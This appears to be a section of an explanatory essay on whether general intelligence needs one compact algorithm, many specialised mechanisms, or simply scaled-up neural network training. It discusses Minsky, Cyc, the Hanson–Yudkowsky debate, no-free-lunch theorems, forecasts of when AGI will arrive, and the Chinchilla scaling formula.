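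If the cortex does run one algorithm, though, ferrets have it too, since a ferret's cortex learned to handle a new sense. Yet ferrets can't learn algebra. Either human brains contain something extra, or the same algorithm can do much more with more neurons and better things to learn from. The second possibility would support the view that scale is enough.

### Whether humans have something that animals lack

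Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, thinks almost every human mind contains an algorithm for general intelligence that other animals lack. In his view, a mind either has this algorithm or doesn't, although a brain with little memory or computing power will use it badly.

Ruthenis divides the ability into two parts. One builds a mental model of anything, including things the mind has never met. The other, which he calls general intelligence proper, is a planning method that can use any such model immediately. Suppose someone who has completely forgotten noughts and crosses hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects the person to win easily. People can see from the rules that the centre square is valuable before they have played a single game, even in their heads. By contrast, an animal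 that finds a new fruit has to taste it, and it learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it at the same time.

His evidence that humans are fully general is that they keep managing to understand what they study. People can work out why any animal behaves as it does, and scientists have yet to find anything that the human mind can't model, given enough memory. If minds were only bundles of special skills, he would expect animals such as octopuses to do useful things that people could never understand. This is suggestive, but people might not notice a blind spot in their own minds. A fact they could never grasp would look like an ordinary unsolved problem, or they might not see a problem at all.

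One critic asked Ruthenis exactly where the sharp line between humans and animals is supposed to be, and considered three places for it:

- The line could be in the basic design of the machine. Being a universal machine is a real threshold, but computers crossed it decades ago without becoming intelligent.
- It could be in the algorithm. General planning methods already exist, AIXI and its approximations among them, and switching to them has improved results much less than other changes have.
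- It could be in the content, meaning the concepts and tricks that a mind has picked up. The critic thinks this is where humans pulled ahead, because language and culture let them pass on what they learned. But content builds up gradually, with no sharp line anywhere.

On this account, a chimpanzee may run much the same learning algorithm as a person but have far less to apply it to. Ruthenis replied that using language and culture depends on the general algorithm, since a new concept is useless to a mind that can't plan with it. Another participant added that if ordinary animal learning were enough for culture, many more species ought to have at least the culture of early humans. The critic still preferred a theory with one difference between humans and chimpanzees to a theory with two. This position is close to the one Robin Hanson took in his earlier debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Neither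 side could point to an experiment that would settle the question.

It is also unclear how to test an AI system for this algorithm. A second critic suggested removing every mention of some scientific field from the training data and checking whether the system could reinvent it. Ruthenis considered a similar test, in which the training data stops at some date and the system has to make the discoveries that came later. If those discoveries came only a few years later, the system might succeed by combining existing ideas from distant subjects that no single person knows. If they came eighty years later, most humans would fail too, and he counts them as generally intelligent. He allowed that some interval in between might be suitable, but doubted that anyone could identify it.

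### Why nobody would have found it yet

One objection is that if the algorithm were simple and enormously valuable, someone should have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he gives a few examples of inventions that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that has carried a million-dollar prize for years. Nobody has solved it, but that doesn't mean the proof must be long, since many proofs look elegant once someone has found them.

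His main reply is that the cortex is a working example nobody understands. Dozens of theories describe what its six layers do, and they contradict one another. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation that learns language, does science and runs companies, but the existing simulations are unimpressive toys.

A critic objected that even the right algorithm would do nothing interesting without a good environment and people to learn from, and noted that there are no brilliant feral children. Byrnes agreed that someone would have to provide the environment but doubted that this would be hard, suggesting simulated blocks to stack and free use of the internet. He added that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. This is a good answer to the claim that people learn only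 by imitation, but those children had each other and a human society around them. The critic's basic point therefore still holds, and researchers could already have the right algorithm without knowing it, because they haven't given it the right environment and people to learn from.

Ruthenis explains the delay differently. He thinks the general algorithm is useful only once a system already has a rich model of the world and a large stock of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Specialised methods do better on small problems, so small experiments would never reveal the general algorithm.

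Byrnes similarly expects the new kind of AI to look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes extremely powerful. Both explanations are possible, but they make the view very hard to refute, since its supporters already expect to see no promising prototype.

Byrnes also considers the reply that a new kind of AI would just be another form of machine learning. He answers that different learning methods can get very different results from the same amount of computation, so we may learn little about the next method from current trends. He also addresses the suggestion that language models will discover the new method themselves, saying that they will probably help in the way that Google and programming libraries help.

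### The argument that several ideas are missing

Other people who expect a breakthrough think it will take more than one. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, argues in five steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A piece of silicon doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge by default. Before looking at any evidence, one should therefore think that general intelligence is probably a long way off.
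3. There isn't strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. One should therefore be fairly uncertain about when it will arrive, leaning somewhat towards sooner.
5. Being this uncertain means spreading one's probability over many years, so most of it falls well beyond the next few.

Demski accepts the first step but thinks the ideas will be easier to find. He thinks AI research has mainly lacked the labour to carry out ideas. A professor may have a design for a mind that would take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI tools cut this to a few weeks, people could try all the neglected ideas and learn from the results. Tsvi doubts this would help much. He thinks most people never have an idea of the necessary kind and an epochal genius has several, so giving researchers ten times as much free time won't produce ten times as many such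 ideas.

Tsvi also argues that evolution found ideas researchers lack because natural selection works on whole lives. It can favour a mutation that builds a better mind over twenty years as readily as one that speeds up a reaction by half a second. AI researchers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small training runs. He expects them to find the easy ideas and miss those that take years to show a benefit, though he also thinks they will succeed about a million times faster than evolution did. Demski agrees about the difference in feedback.

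On the second step, Demski agrees that silicon doesn't become intelligent by itself, but says it is much more likely to when people are trying to make it intelligent. He denies that intelligent silicon must therefore be a long way off, because the same reasoning would have implied that bridges were a long way off too.

I​ think he is right about this.

Steel was no more likely to form a bridge by itself the day before the first steel bridge opened than a thousand years earlier, so we can't use that fact to estimate how long the wait would be. The conclusion needs a stronger first premise, that there are several missing ideas and that they are rare and difficult. In his closing remarks, Tsvi answers that people trying to build a bridge do make one more likely soon, but that forecasting "a few years" requires knowing what is still missing. He adds that, ideally, someone would already have shown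 the core elements working. That also seems right, and it counts equally against confident forecasts of a long wait and of a short one.

Most of the dialogue is about the third step. Demski says he can talk to his computer much as he would to a person, which looks like strong evidence that researchers have many of the ideas. Tsvi replies that when a machine does something impressive, people rightly conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought, but forget to conclude that the task also needed less general intelligence than they thought.

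They also disagree about the evidence on learning. Language models need far more text than a person does, which suggests that the models lack something. Demski cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a human learns from. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Demski thinks a bigger effort might reach the level of GPT-4. Tsvi objects that GPT-2 is much worse than current models, so the result proves little. The result does count against the claim that such networks can't learn grammar from a human amount of data, but Demski's suggestion about GPT-4 is a guess.

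Tsvi's deeper worry is about where new concepts come from. He thinks a child forms the idea of a chair largely on their own and then learns the word, whereas a language model mostly copies the concept from people. The model can't easily copy the process of invention, because mathematicians publish their proofs and leave out the false starts and half-formed ideas. Demski thinks near-term training data and networks will be enough to learn this too, and he calls it a probable crux of the whole disagreement. Both were judging the models of 2025, so their examples will date quickly, but Tsvi made some predictions about language models that can be tested later.

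Demski doesn't address the last two steps separately, but he explains why he won't spread his probability evenly over time. Companies can't keep increasing their spending on computation at the current rate much beyond 2030, so if the current approach is going to work, it will most likely do so before then. If it hasn't worked by then, that will be some evidence that it never will. He doesn't expect computation to be enough by itself, and puts the chance of superintelligence by mid-2030 at no more than 10% if only the scale of training changes.

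At the start of the dialogue, Demski gave about a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would happen before 2030. He lowered this to about 30% by the end, after going through the next few years step by step and noticing that major changes in training methods had been arriving only about once every two years. At that rate, either one or two more such changes would have to be enough to produce an explosion, or scaling would have to produce one before the money ran out. Tsvi's estimate was around 1% or lower. Demski's shift is weak evidence, since he had said at the outset that his forecasts tend to follow whomever he has talked to most recently.

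### One core or several ideas

Byrnes and Ruthenis expect one central discovery, while Tsvi expects several. Nielsen is closer to Tsvi than the title of his essay suggests. He thinks simple, powerful ideas are the key to AI, but that the field will need many of them. He approvingly quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said some of the developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

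The expected wait depends heavily on the number of missing ideas. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of being found in any given year. If only one is missing, the average wait is 20 years, and the chance of finding it within five years is about 23%. If five are missing and people look for all of them at once, the average wait for all five is about 45 years, and the chance of finding them all within five years is about 0.06%. The 5% is invented, and real discoveries are not independent, since one idea often leads to the next. But two people who agree on how hard each idea is to find could still differ by a factor of several hundred on the chance of finding them all within five years, because they disagree about how many are missing.

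They should also expect progress to look different. If several ideas are missing, each discovery might bring a visible improvement, which would give outsiders some warning. Byrnes expects very little warning. He guesses that the new kind of AI could train on something like a single gaming graphics card, and that researchers would need at most about thirty person-years of work to take it from its first impressive results to superintelligence. That might take two years or almost no time. He thinks it will "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years, but doesn't claim to know.

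Byrnes allows that the brain uses many smaller tricks, but he thinks that once researchers understand the core, they can look up the rest in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. He also argues that slow progress would require a specific bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. But nobody has built this kind of AI, and engineers often discover the bottleneck only after they have a working machine.

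## The view that intelligence is many mechanisms

Marvin Minsky thought that intelligence has no core. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described the mind as a huge collection of different processes, none of which is intelligent by itself. The economist Robin Hanson similarly thinks that a capable AI system needs an enormous amount of accumulated knowledge and many modest tools, and that its overall design matters much less. Both accept that a machine could be intelligent, but they don't expect the procedure to be short.

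### Minsky's society of mind

Minsky came to this view partly by building a robot. In the late 1960s he, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT connected a computer to a camera and a mechanical hand, and tried to make the robot copy structures built from children's blocks. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that they had to write hundreds of small programs, and that no single method was enough even for building a tower. For example, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the camera alone, so it also needed information about which objects it was likely to see.

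Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI, had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality" that wanders among its goals like an explorer. Minsky replaced the explorer with "agents", each about as simple as one subroutine in a computer program, which combine into larger "agencies". He proposed many kinds of parts, including these:

- A K-line switches on a group of agents that worked well together before. It can bring back the false starts as well as the solution, so the mind remembers how it solved the problem.
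- A difference-engine compares the present situation with a goal and calls up methods for reducing each difference.
- A censor blocks a line of thought that has led to mistakes in the past. Minsky suggested that most of what people know might be knowledge of what not to do.
- A mental manager decides which agents to use. If two of them disagree, it doesn't average their answers but brings in a third that looks at the problem differently.

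Minsky assumed that every method fails fairly often. In Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, he says that the brain has more or less solved the problem of organising such methods so that the whole still works. He puts it more bluntly in the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness* of his book: "The trick is that there is no trick." Minsky thought it was a mistake to imitate physicists in studying intelligence, whereas Nielsen took encouragement from Newton's theory of gravity. Minsky saw no reason to expect one principle behind the thousands of specialised systems that evolution had built into the brain over hundreds of millions of years.

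The robot is fairly weak evidence for this. Researchers in the 1960s needed hundreds of programs for it, but they may have lacked a method that could learn most of those skills by itself. Singh also says that few people have tried to implement much of the theory, partly because Minsky presented it in scattered fragments. So we don't know whether a machine built this way would be generally intelligent.

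### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Much of the disagreement was about whether one better design for a mind could make that much difference.

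Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, use those to build better tools still, and so on. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had anticipated later software by decades, yet his tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

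In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. A city works well when people get many details right, so nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities and use it to design a vastly better New York. He thinks minds are like this too. He accepted that architecture could affect how fast an AI system improves, but doubted that people would soon find a new architecture that mattered as much as Yudkowsky expected.

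Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case was different because his tools didn't feed back strongly enough into the minds making the improvements. He also put much more weight than Hanson did on how a mind works inside. Their sharpest exchange was about Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to write down common sense by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier programs that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this reasonable. Yudkowsky called nearly everything in Cyc "fake knowledge" and proposed testing a program by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. He thought the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc could perhaps count and check some simple logic.

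Hanson replied that replacing every word a person spoke or heard would also destroy their ability to converse. Yudkowsky pointed out that a trainer can get a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but can't explain to it what the signs mean, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers can already do many things that chimpanzees can't, and that nobody knew which weak ability would lead to stronger ones.

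In hindsight, Yudkowsky was right to expect little from Cyc, but his test doesn't explain what was wrong with it. Language models also receive words as arbitrary numbers, and they can hold a conversation, so Cyc's arbitrary symbols weren't the whole problem.

Yudkowsky's side has a better argument in a passage from the website Arbital, quoted in *Secret sauce for intelligence*. Like Byrnes's argument, it starts from humans' success in many fields that evolution can't have prepared them for. The conclusion is that these fields must share hidden subproblems, which humans solve better than chimpanzees do. But this leaves open how many changes it took, and whether they were new algorithms, improvements to old ones or just bigger brains. Hanson later said that the key dispute was over the number and "lumpiness" of the insights needed, meaning how unequal they are in importance. He conceded that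 neither view was easy to prove wrong.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all learners do equally well on average across all possible problems, which seems to prove that no general method can exist.

Suppose an island has three kinds of mushroom, red, brown and white, and each kind is either edible or poisonous. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. Two visitors learn that the red kind is edible, which leaves four. One guesses that the other two kinds are also edible, and the other guesses that both are poisonous.

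| Brown and white are in fact | Guess "both edible" | Guess "both poisonous" |
|---|---|---|
| edible, edible | 2 right | 0 right |
| edible, poisonous | 1 right | 1 right |
| poisonous, edible | 1 right | 1 right |
| poisonous, poisonous | 0 right | 2 right |
| Average | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Both visitors average 50%, and so would anyone else, because any guess about the brown kind is right in two of the four cases. Testing the brown kind wouldn't help with the white one either. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, for any number of inputs, every learner averages 50% on unseen cases across all yes/no problems.

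*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay by the LessWrong writer DragonGod, uses these theorems to argue for something like Minsky's view. It calls general intelligence "compact" if one efficient method works across real-world problems without being a combination of many narrow ones. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If all problems were equally likely, no method would beat any other.
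2. The real world has structure, so some methods do better than others. But structure comes in degrees.
3. The less structure the world has, the more a good problem solver will need separate methods for separate problems.
4. Humans are the best example of general intelligence available, and their brains look like collections of narrow methods.
5. The world therefore probably doesn't have enough structure for a compact method to work well.

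The evidence for step 4 is mostly about perception. Damage to one region of the brain can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a very rare condition leaves people able to tell faces apart but unable to recognise objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish human faces and monkey faces about equally well, but by nine months they are better with human faces. People who practise chess or the piano may also develop brain circuits for that skill. DragonGod thinks people have some general machinery, which mainly builds these specialised circuits.

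The theorems do not favour a collection of methods. If the island visitor consults a committee of specialists and has a clever rule for choosing among them, the committee's answer about whether brown mushrooms are edible will still be right half the time on average. The case for many mechanisms therefore depends on the brain, where specialisation is ambiguous evidence, since the ferret experiment suggests that a uniform learner can also develop specialised regions. DragonGod mentions similar evidence, that the visual cortex of people born blind can take on reading Braille, and says that evolution may have missed a compact design. DragonGod describes the essay as exploratory and unconfident.

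A commenter also questioned step 3, using the example of searching for high ground on a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes. The plain has a lot of structure to exploit, but a good searcher has to learn about each spike separately. A highly structured world could therefore still require many methods.

### The world is not a random draw

The usual reply to the theorems is that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. On the mushroom island, suppose there is a 50% chance that brown and white are both edible like red, and that the other three cases are equally likely. The visitor who guesses "both edible" now gets 67% right on average, and the one who guesses "both poisonous" gets 33%. Raising the chance of one case from 25% to 50% has made one learner twice as accurate as another.

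Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that in the real world, data with low Kolmogorov complexity are consistently more likely than other data. Fewer than one in a million random files could be shortened by 21 bits or more, whereas real datasets usually compress well. A learner that prefers simple explanations should therefore do well on many different subjects. This preference is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner choose one explanation over others that fit its data equally well.

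They tested whether neural networks have this bias. In one experiment, they turned each row of data tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into a small picture, with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on the pictures. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the network's specialised design should have been a handicap, but it still predicted well. In another, they gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas. For instance, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. Even an untrained GPT-2 favoured simple, repetitive sequences.

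These results are a good answer to anyone who cites the theorems against general learning, and Goldblum and colleagues say the theorems should play no part in the discussion. But success at narrow tasks like predicting flight delays doesn't show that a preference for simplicity is enough for general intelligence. A learner must also be able to carry out the simple rule it prefers. The version of the paper published in 2024 cites later work in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, failed at simple problems with a recursive structure. A standard transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it can't run some short algorithms that would give the right answer.

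### Cyc, common sense written by hand

Cyc is the largest attempt to build intelligence out of separately written parts. Lenat started it in 1984 and wanted his staff to enter knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of what they entered: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

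To find such facts, the staff looked at ordinary sentences and asked what the writer expected readers to know already. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn instead of the horse. A reader has to know that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The staff then made each fact as general as they could, for example by replacing "horses have heads" with "animals have heads", and wrote it in a formal logical language.

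A good general rule could save a lot of work. Cyc would have needed about a hundred million separate rules to distinguish every pair among 10,000 kinds of living things, such as a rule that a moose isn't a mouse. The staff instead gave it the biological classification of species and one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other.

Cyc also needed methods for drawing conclusions from its rules. A general theorem prover could in principle work on anything in the logical language, but it was far too slow, so the team wrote specialised reasoners. One stores chains of locations in advance, so that Cyc can infer at once that Austin is in the Milky Way, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The theorem prover remained as a last resort until the team noticed that over a million queries in a row had timed out there.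 They switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

Liu's *Cyc* reports that the project took about 2,000 person-years, cost 200 million dollars and produced 30 million rules, and it finds no evidence of general intelligence. The figures also suggest that Cyc never began to learn for itself on a large scale. Lenat's 1995 article reports about a million handmade rules after roughly 100 person-years, or 10,000 rules per person-year, while Liu's totals work out to 15,000. These numbers are rough and the two counts may not cover the same things, but the rate should have risen much more if Cyc had started to teach itself. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the company behind Cyc was still interviewing experts and reading documents to add knowledge to the system.

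People disagree about what went wrong with Cyc. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, treats it as a magnificent experiment in describing the world with logic, much as Aristotle and Leibniz used it, and thinks it showed the need for something beyond logic. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on other researchers, possibly because it was a closed system. Lenat's co-author Gary Marcus writes in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", though he doesn't expect anyone to replace language models with Cyc itself.

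Cyc's failure is strong evidence against writing common sense by hand, but much weaker evidence against the idea of many mechanisms, because Cyc's general method was useless and its specialised ones did all the reasoning. Cyc also wasn't a fair test of Minsky's theory, because most of its content was logical statements and it had little of the variety he thought essential.

Hanson's view has held up less well. He wrote in 2008 that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's. Language models instead learned a great deal from ordinary text. Hanson may have been right that a capable system needs a lot of knowledge, but people didn't have to enter it one rule at a time.

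### Whether the selector is the real algorithm

A standard objection to the many-mechanisms view is that something has to choose which mechanism to use. If that selector can find a suitable method for any problem, then it is itself a general algorithm, and Minsky's collection is just the set of methods it chooses from.

DragonGod more or less accepts this and describes general intelligence as an algorithm for selecting or generating narrow methods. Minsky could have replied that the mind has many managers and keeps acquiring new ones as it grows. But the rejoinder still holds, because any finite collection of programs, managers included, can be combined with the rules for how they interact into one larger program. If Minsky's society can run on a computer, it is an algorithm in that sense.

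But the same argument works for Block's giant table of conversations. A few lines of code can select the right branch of the table, and nobody would call those lines an algorithm for intelligence, because all the intelligent work went into the entries. Cyc also has a selector, which offers each problem to all of Cyc's reasoners, runs the most efficient one that can make progress, and repeats. This loop is short and works on any subject, but it can only use reasoners that somebody has already written. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, its staff asked human experts how they did it so quickly, and often wrote another reasoner as a result.

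A selector that can make its own tools is much more impressive. The commenter on DragonGod's essay distinguished a mind with a fixed set of special methods from one that can generate new methods when it needs them. Improving the process that generates methods could help in every subject, even though getting better at chess wouldn't make anyone better at Go. DragonGod agreed that the essay was mostly about the second kind of mind. Such a mind seems to differ from a general learning algorithm only in that it ends up with many specialised parts.

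Goldblum and colleagues show that choosing a method doesn't need human judgement. Suppose a program has 100 million trained models to choose from and picks the one that does best on 20,000 test examples. The winner's test error is still a good guide to its error on new examples, because the calculation depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. They find that, with more than 99% probability, the error on new examples will be less than 3.4 percentage points worse than the test error, though the formula they give yields about 2.4 points. They call this an impractical algorithm, since somebody would have to train 100 million models first. The calculation also doesn't guarantee that any of the models is good.

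The relevant measure is therefore how much people have to supply. The length of the recipe is the length of the selector plus the length of every mechanism that the selector can't find or build for itself in a reasonable time. Suppose a selector takes 1,000 lines of code and a mind needs 1,100 mechanisms of 500 lines each. If people have to write all of them, the recipe is 551,000 lines long. If the selector can learn all but ten, the recipe is 6,000 lines long, though the finished mind could be just as complicated.

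The condition about time is essential because Levin search, a very short selector, could need around 2^800 steps to find a mechanism that is 800 bits long. Writing that mechanism into the recipe adds only 800 bits. A recipe therefore needs a long list of ready-made parts unless its selector is good enough to find most of them in time.

Put this way, Minsky and the people looking for a compact algorithm disagree about how long the program has to be. It could be much longer than Nielsen's thousand lines and still much shorter than the 20 million that would fit in the genome. Brains and Cyc show that a capable system may use many specialised methods, but they provide little evidence about how many must be there from the start. Minsky could therefore be right that an adult mind uses many mechanisms but wrong about how much of it anyone would have to write.

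## The view that a simple learning procedure is enough at scale

Many neural network researchers think the algorithm for general intelligence is the learning procedure already used to train neural networks, and that no further idea about learning is needed. In their view, everything complicated about intelligence ends up in the data and the trained weights. They expect a large enough network to develop whatever it needs while learning to predict enough data, so nobody would have to write Minsky's mechanisms by hand or work out how the cortex learns.

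### The training procedure written out

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training code then scores it on the token that actually came next:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ_{t=1…T} ln p_θ(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for all the weights, T is the number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model gives that token. L is called the loss. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2 after the first five words. That word adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the sum. A probability of 0.5 would add only about 0.69, and a probability of 1 would add nothing.

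The code then changes the weights by gradient descent:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

∇L(θ) lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up. η is a small number that sets the step size. If the rate for some weight is 3 and η is 0.001, the weight goes down by 0.003. Engineers usually use a version that adapts the step for each weight, which takes a few more lines.

The two equations leave out the network itself, the formula that turns weights and text into probabilities, but that formula is also short. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is written as a debate between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic. The Believer remarks that a few hundred lines of Python would cover a language model's basic structure. Three hundred lines of forty characters each come to 12 kilobytes. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained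 in 2022, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model is more than ten million times as long as the code, and its training text, at 1.4 trillion tokens, is longer still.

This procedure meets all of Knuth's conditions once somebody has fixed the size of the network, the data and the stopping point. The weights of the model it produces normally stay fixed in use, yet GPT-3 could often do an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples in its input. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls this meta-learning and emphasises that nobody had designed the network to do it. If that ability keeps growing with scale, a short learning procedure that is not much of a general learner itself could produce one.

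### From the bitter lesson to the scaling hypothesis

The best-known argument for relying on computation comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) says that general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective, by a large margin, over seventy years of AI research. He attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. For example, a researcher with a fixed amount of computation can improve a chess program only by building in what good players know, but a few years later somebody with a much faster machine overtakes that program using plain search.

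Martin (2025) gives computer vision as an example. For decades, researchers designed by hand the features a program should look for in a picture. These features helped at first, but they limited what the programs could learn when more computation became available.

Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. So he would agree with Minsky that a finished mind is a mess, and with Byrnes that the part people have to write could be short.

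The lesson is a generalisation from past cases and may not hold everywhere. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply. This is a good question because much of what people do lacks the clear, easy-to-run test of success that chess, speech recognition and image labelling all have.

Gwern went further than Sutton. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that works fairly uniformly on many kinds of data, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks. He contrasts this with a weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind at the time, where researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one but can then scale each part up.

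GPT-3 prompted the essay. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern had expected the gains from scale to start fading at around 100 billion weights, but they didn't, and in a 2022 follow-up Gwern wrote that the curves still had not bent.

His explanation of why predicting text should lead to intelligence is that the easy ways to improve run out. He gives rough figures for the loss at each stage, measured here in bits per character:

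| What the model has picked up | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Spelling and vocabulary | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | just under 3 |
| Some word order and meaning | about 2 |
| Prose that sounds human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| A human reader's predictions, for comparison | about 0.7 |

The later improvements in prediction are small when measured in bits, but they reflect large gains in ability. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has no idea whether "he" or "she" comes next loses one bit at that word, which is less than 0.02 bits per character averaged over the sentence. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago, or working out who is deceiving whom at a dinner party, lowers the average even less. Gwern argues that a model that predicted text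 as well as human readers do would have to understand everything they understand.

Memorising the text wouldn't be enough. A network could store thousands of sums more easily than it could learn a method of addition, but it couldn't store every sum in a huge collection of text, so eventually learning the method becomes easier. This is Choi's contrast between the multiplication table and the school method, and training pushes the network towards the method.

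Gwern admits that the argument had always felt to him like a magic trick. It shows that a perfect predictor would be intelligent, as AIXI would be, but not that anyone could build one in practice. The necessary text might not exist, or the network might use all its capacity on trivia. He changed his mind because GPT-3 worked.

In 2022 a LessWrong writer called porby made a related argument in *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*. Porby first claims that researchers have already captured far too much of intelligence with far too little effort. GPT-3, like other transformers, can't divide numbers of arbitrary length in one step, but it can write working code and hold a conversation. Porby asks whether the intelligence we care about could be simpler than long division, while acknowledging that this can't be literally true because a general intelligence should be able to learn long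 division. Porby also suspects that the transformer isn't special, because a quite different design appeared to match it at similar sizes.

The argument is open to Tsvi's reply that such tasks may need less general intelligence than people thought. Porby's forecast also doesn't rest on scale alone. It puts the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at around 2030, partly because Porby expects people to easily find much better designs than the transformer.

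Biology gives the view some support. Patel's Believer cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that a human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its mass. But she also found that rodent brains gain fewer neurons than primate brains do as they get bigger. So evolution seems to have needed both scale and a design that scales well.

### The Chinchilla formula

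*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, turned these hopes into a formula. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next.
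- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a finite network.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having finite text.

The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with N = 7 × 10^10 and D = 1.4 × 10^12, the second term is about 0.083 and the third about 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, those terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss is 1.81.

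The hundredfold increase in computation (training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations) halves the part of the loss that training can remove, and by Gwern's argument the hardest abilities are in that part. The gain may look small in terms of probability, since the typical chance that the model gives to the correct token rises only from about 14.4% to 16.3%, but by this formula no model could get above 18.5%.

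The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger network and more text. The best split is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because a small percentage increase in network size would then reduce the loss as much as the same percentage increase in text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that α and β are almost equal in practice. The best number of tokens per parameter is therefore nearly the same for every budget, at around 20.

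According to an influential estimate from 2020, networks should be larger and trained on less text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this estimate was extrapolated from the early part of training, before the runs had settled, which favoured big networks. The DeepMind team tested their own estimate by giving Chinchilla the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. Chinchilla did better. So even people who believe a simple procedure is enough at scale have to find out how to balance network size against the amount of text, and getting this wrong can waste a lot of money.

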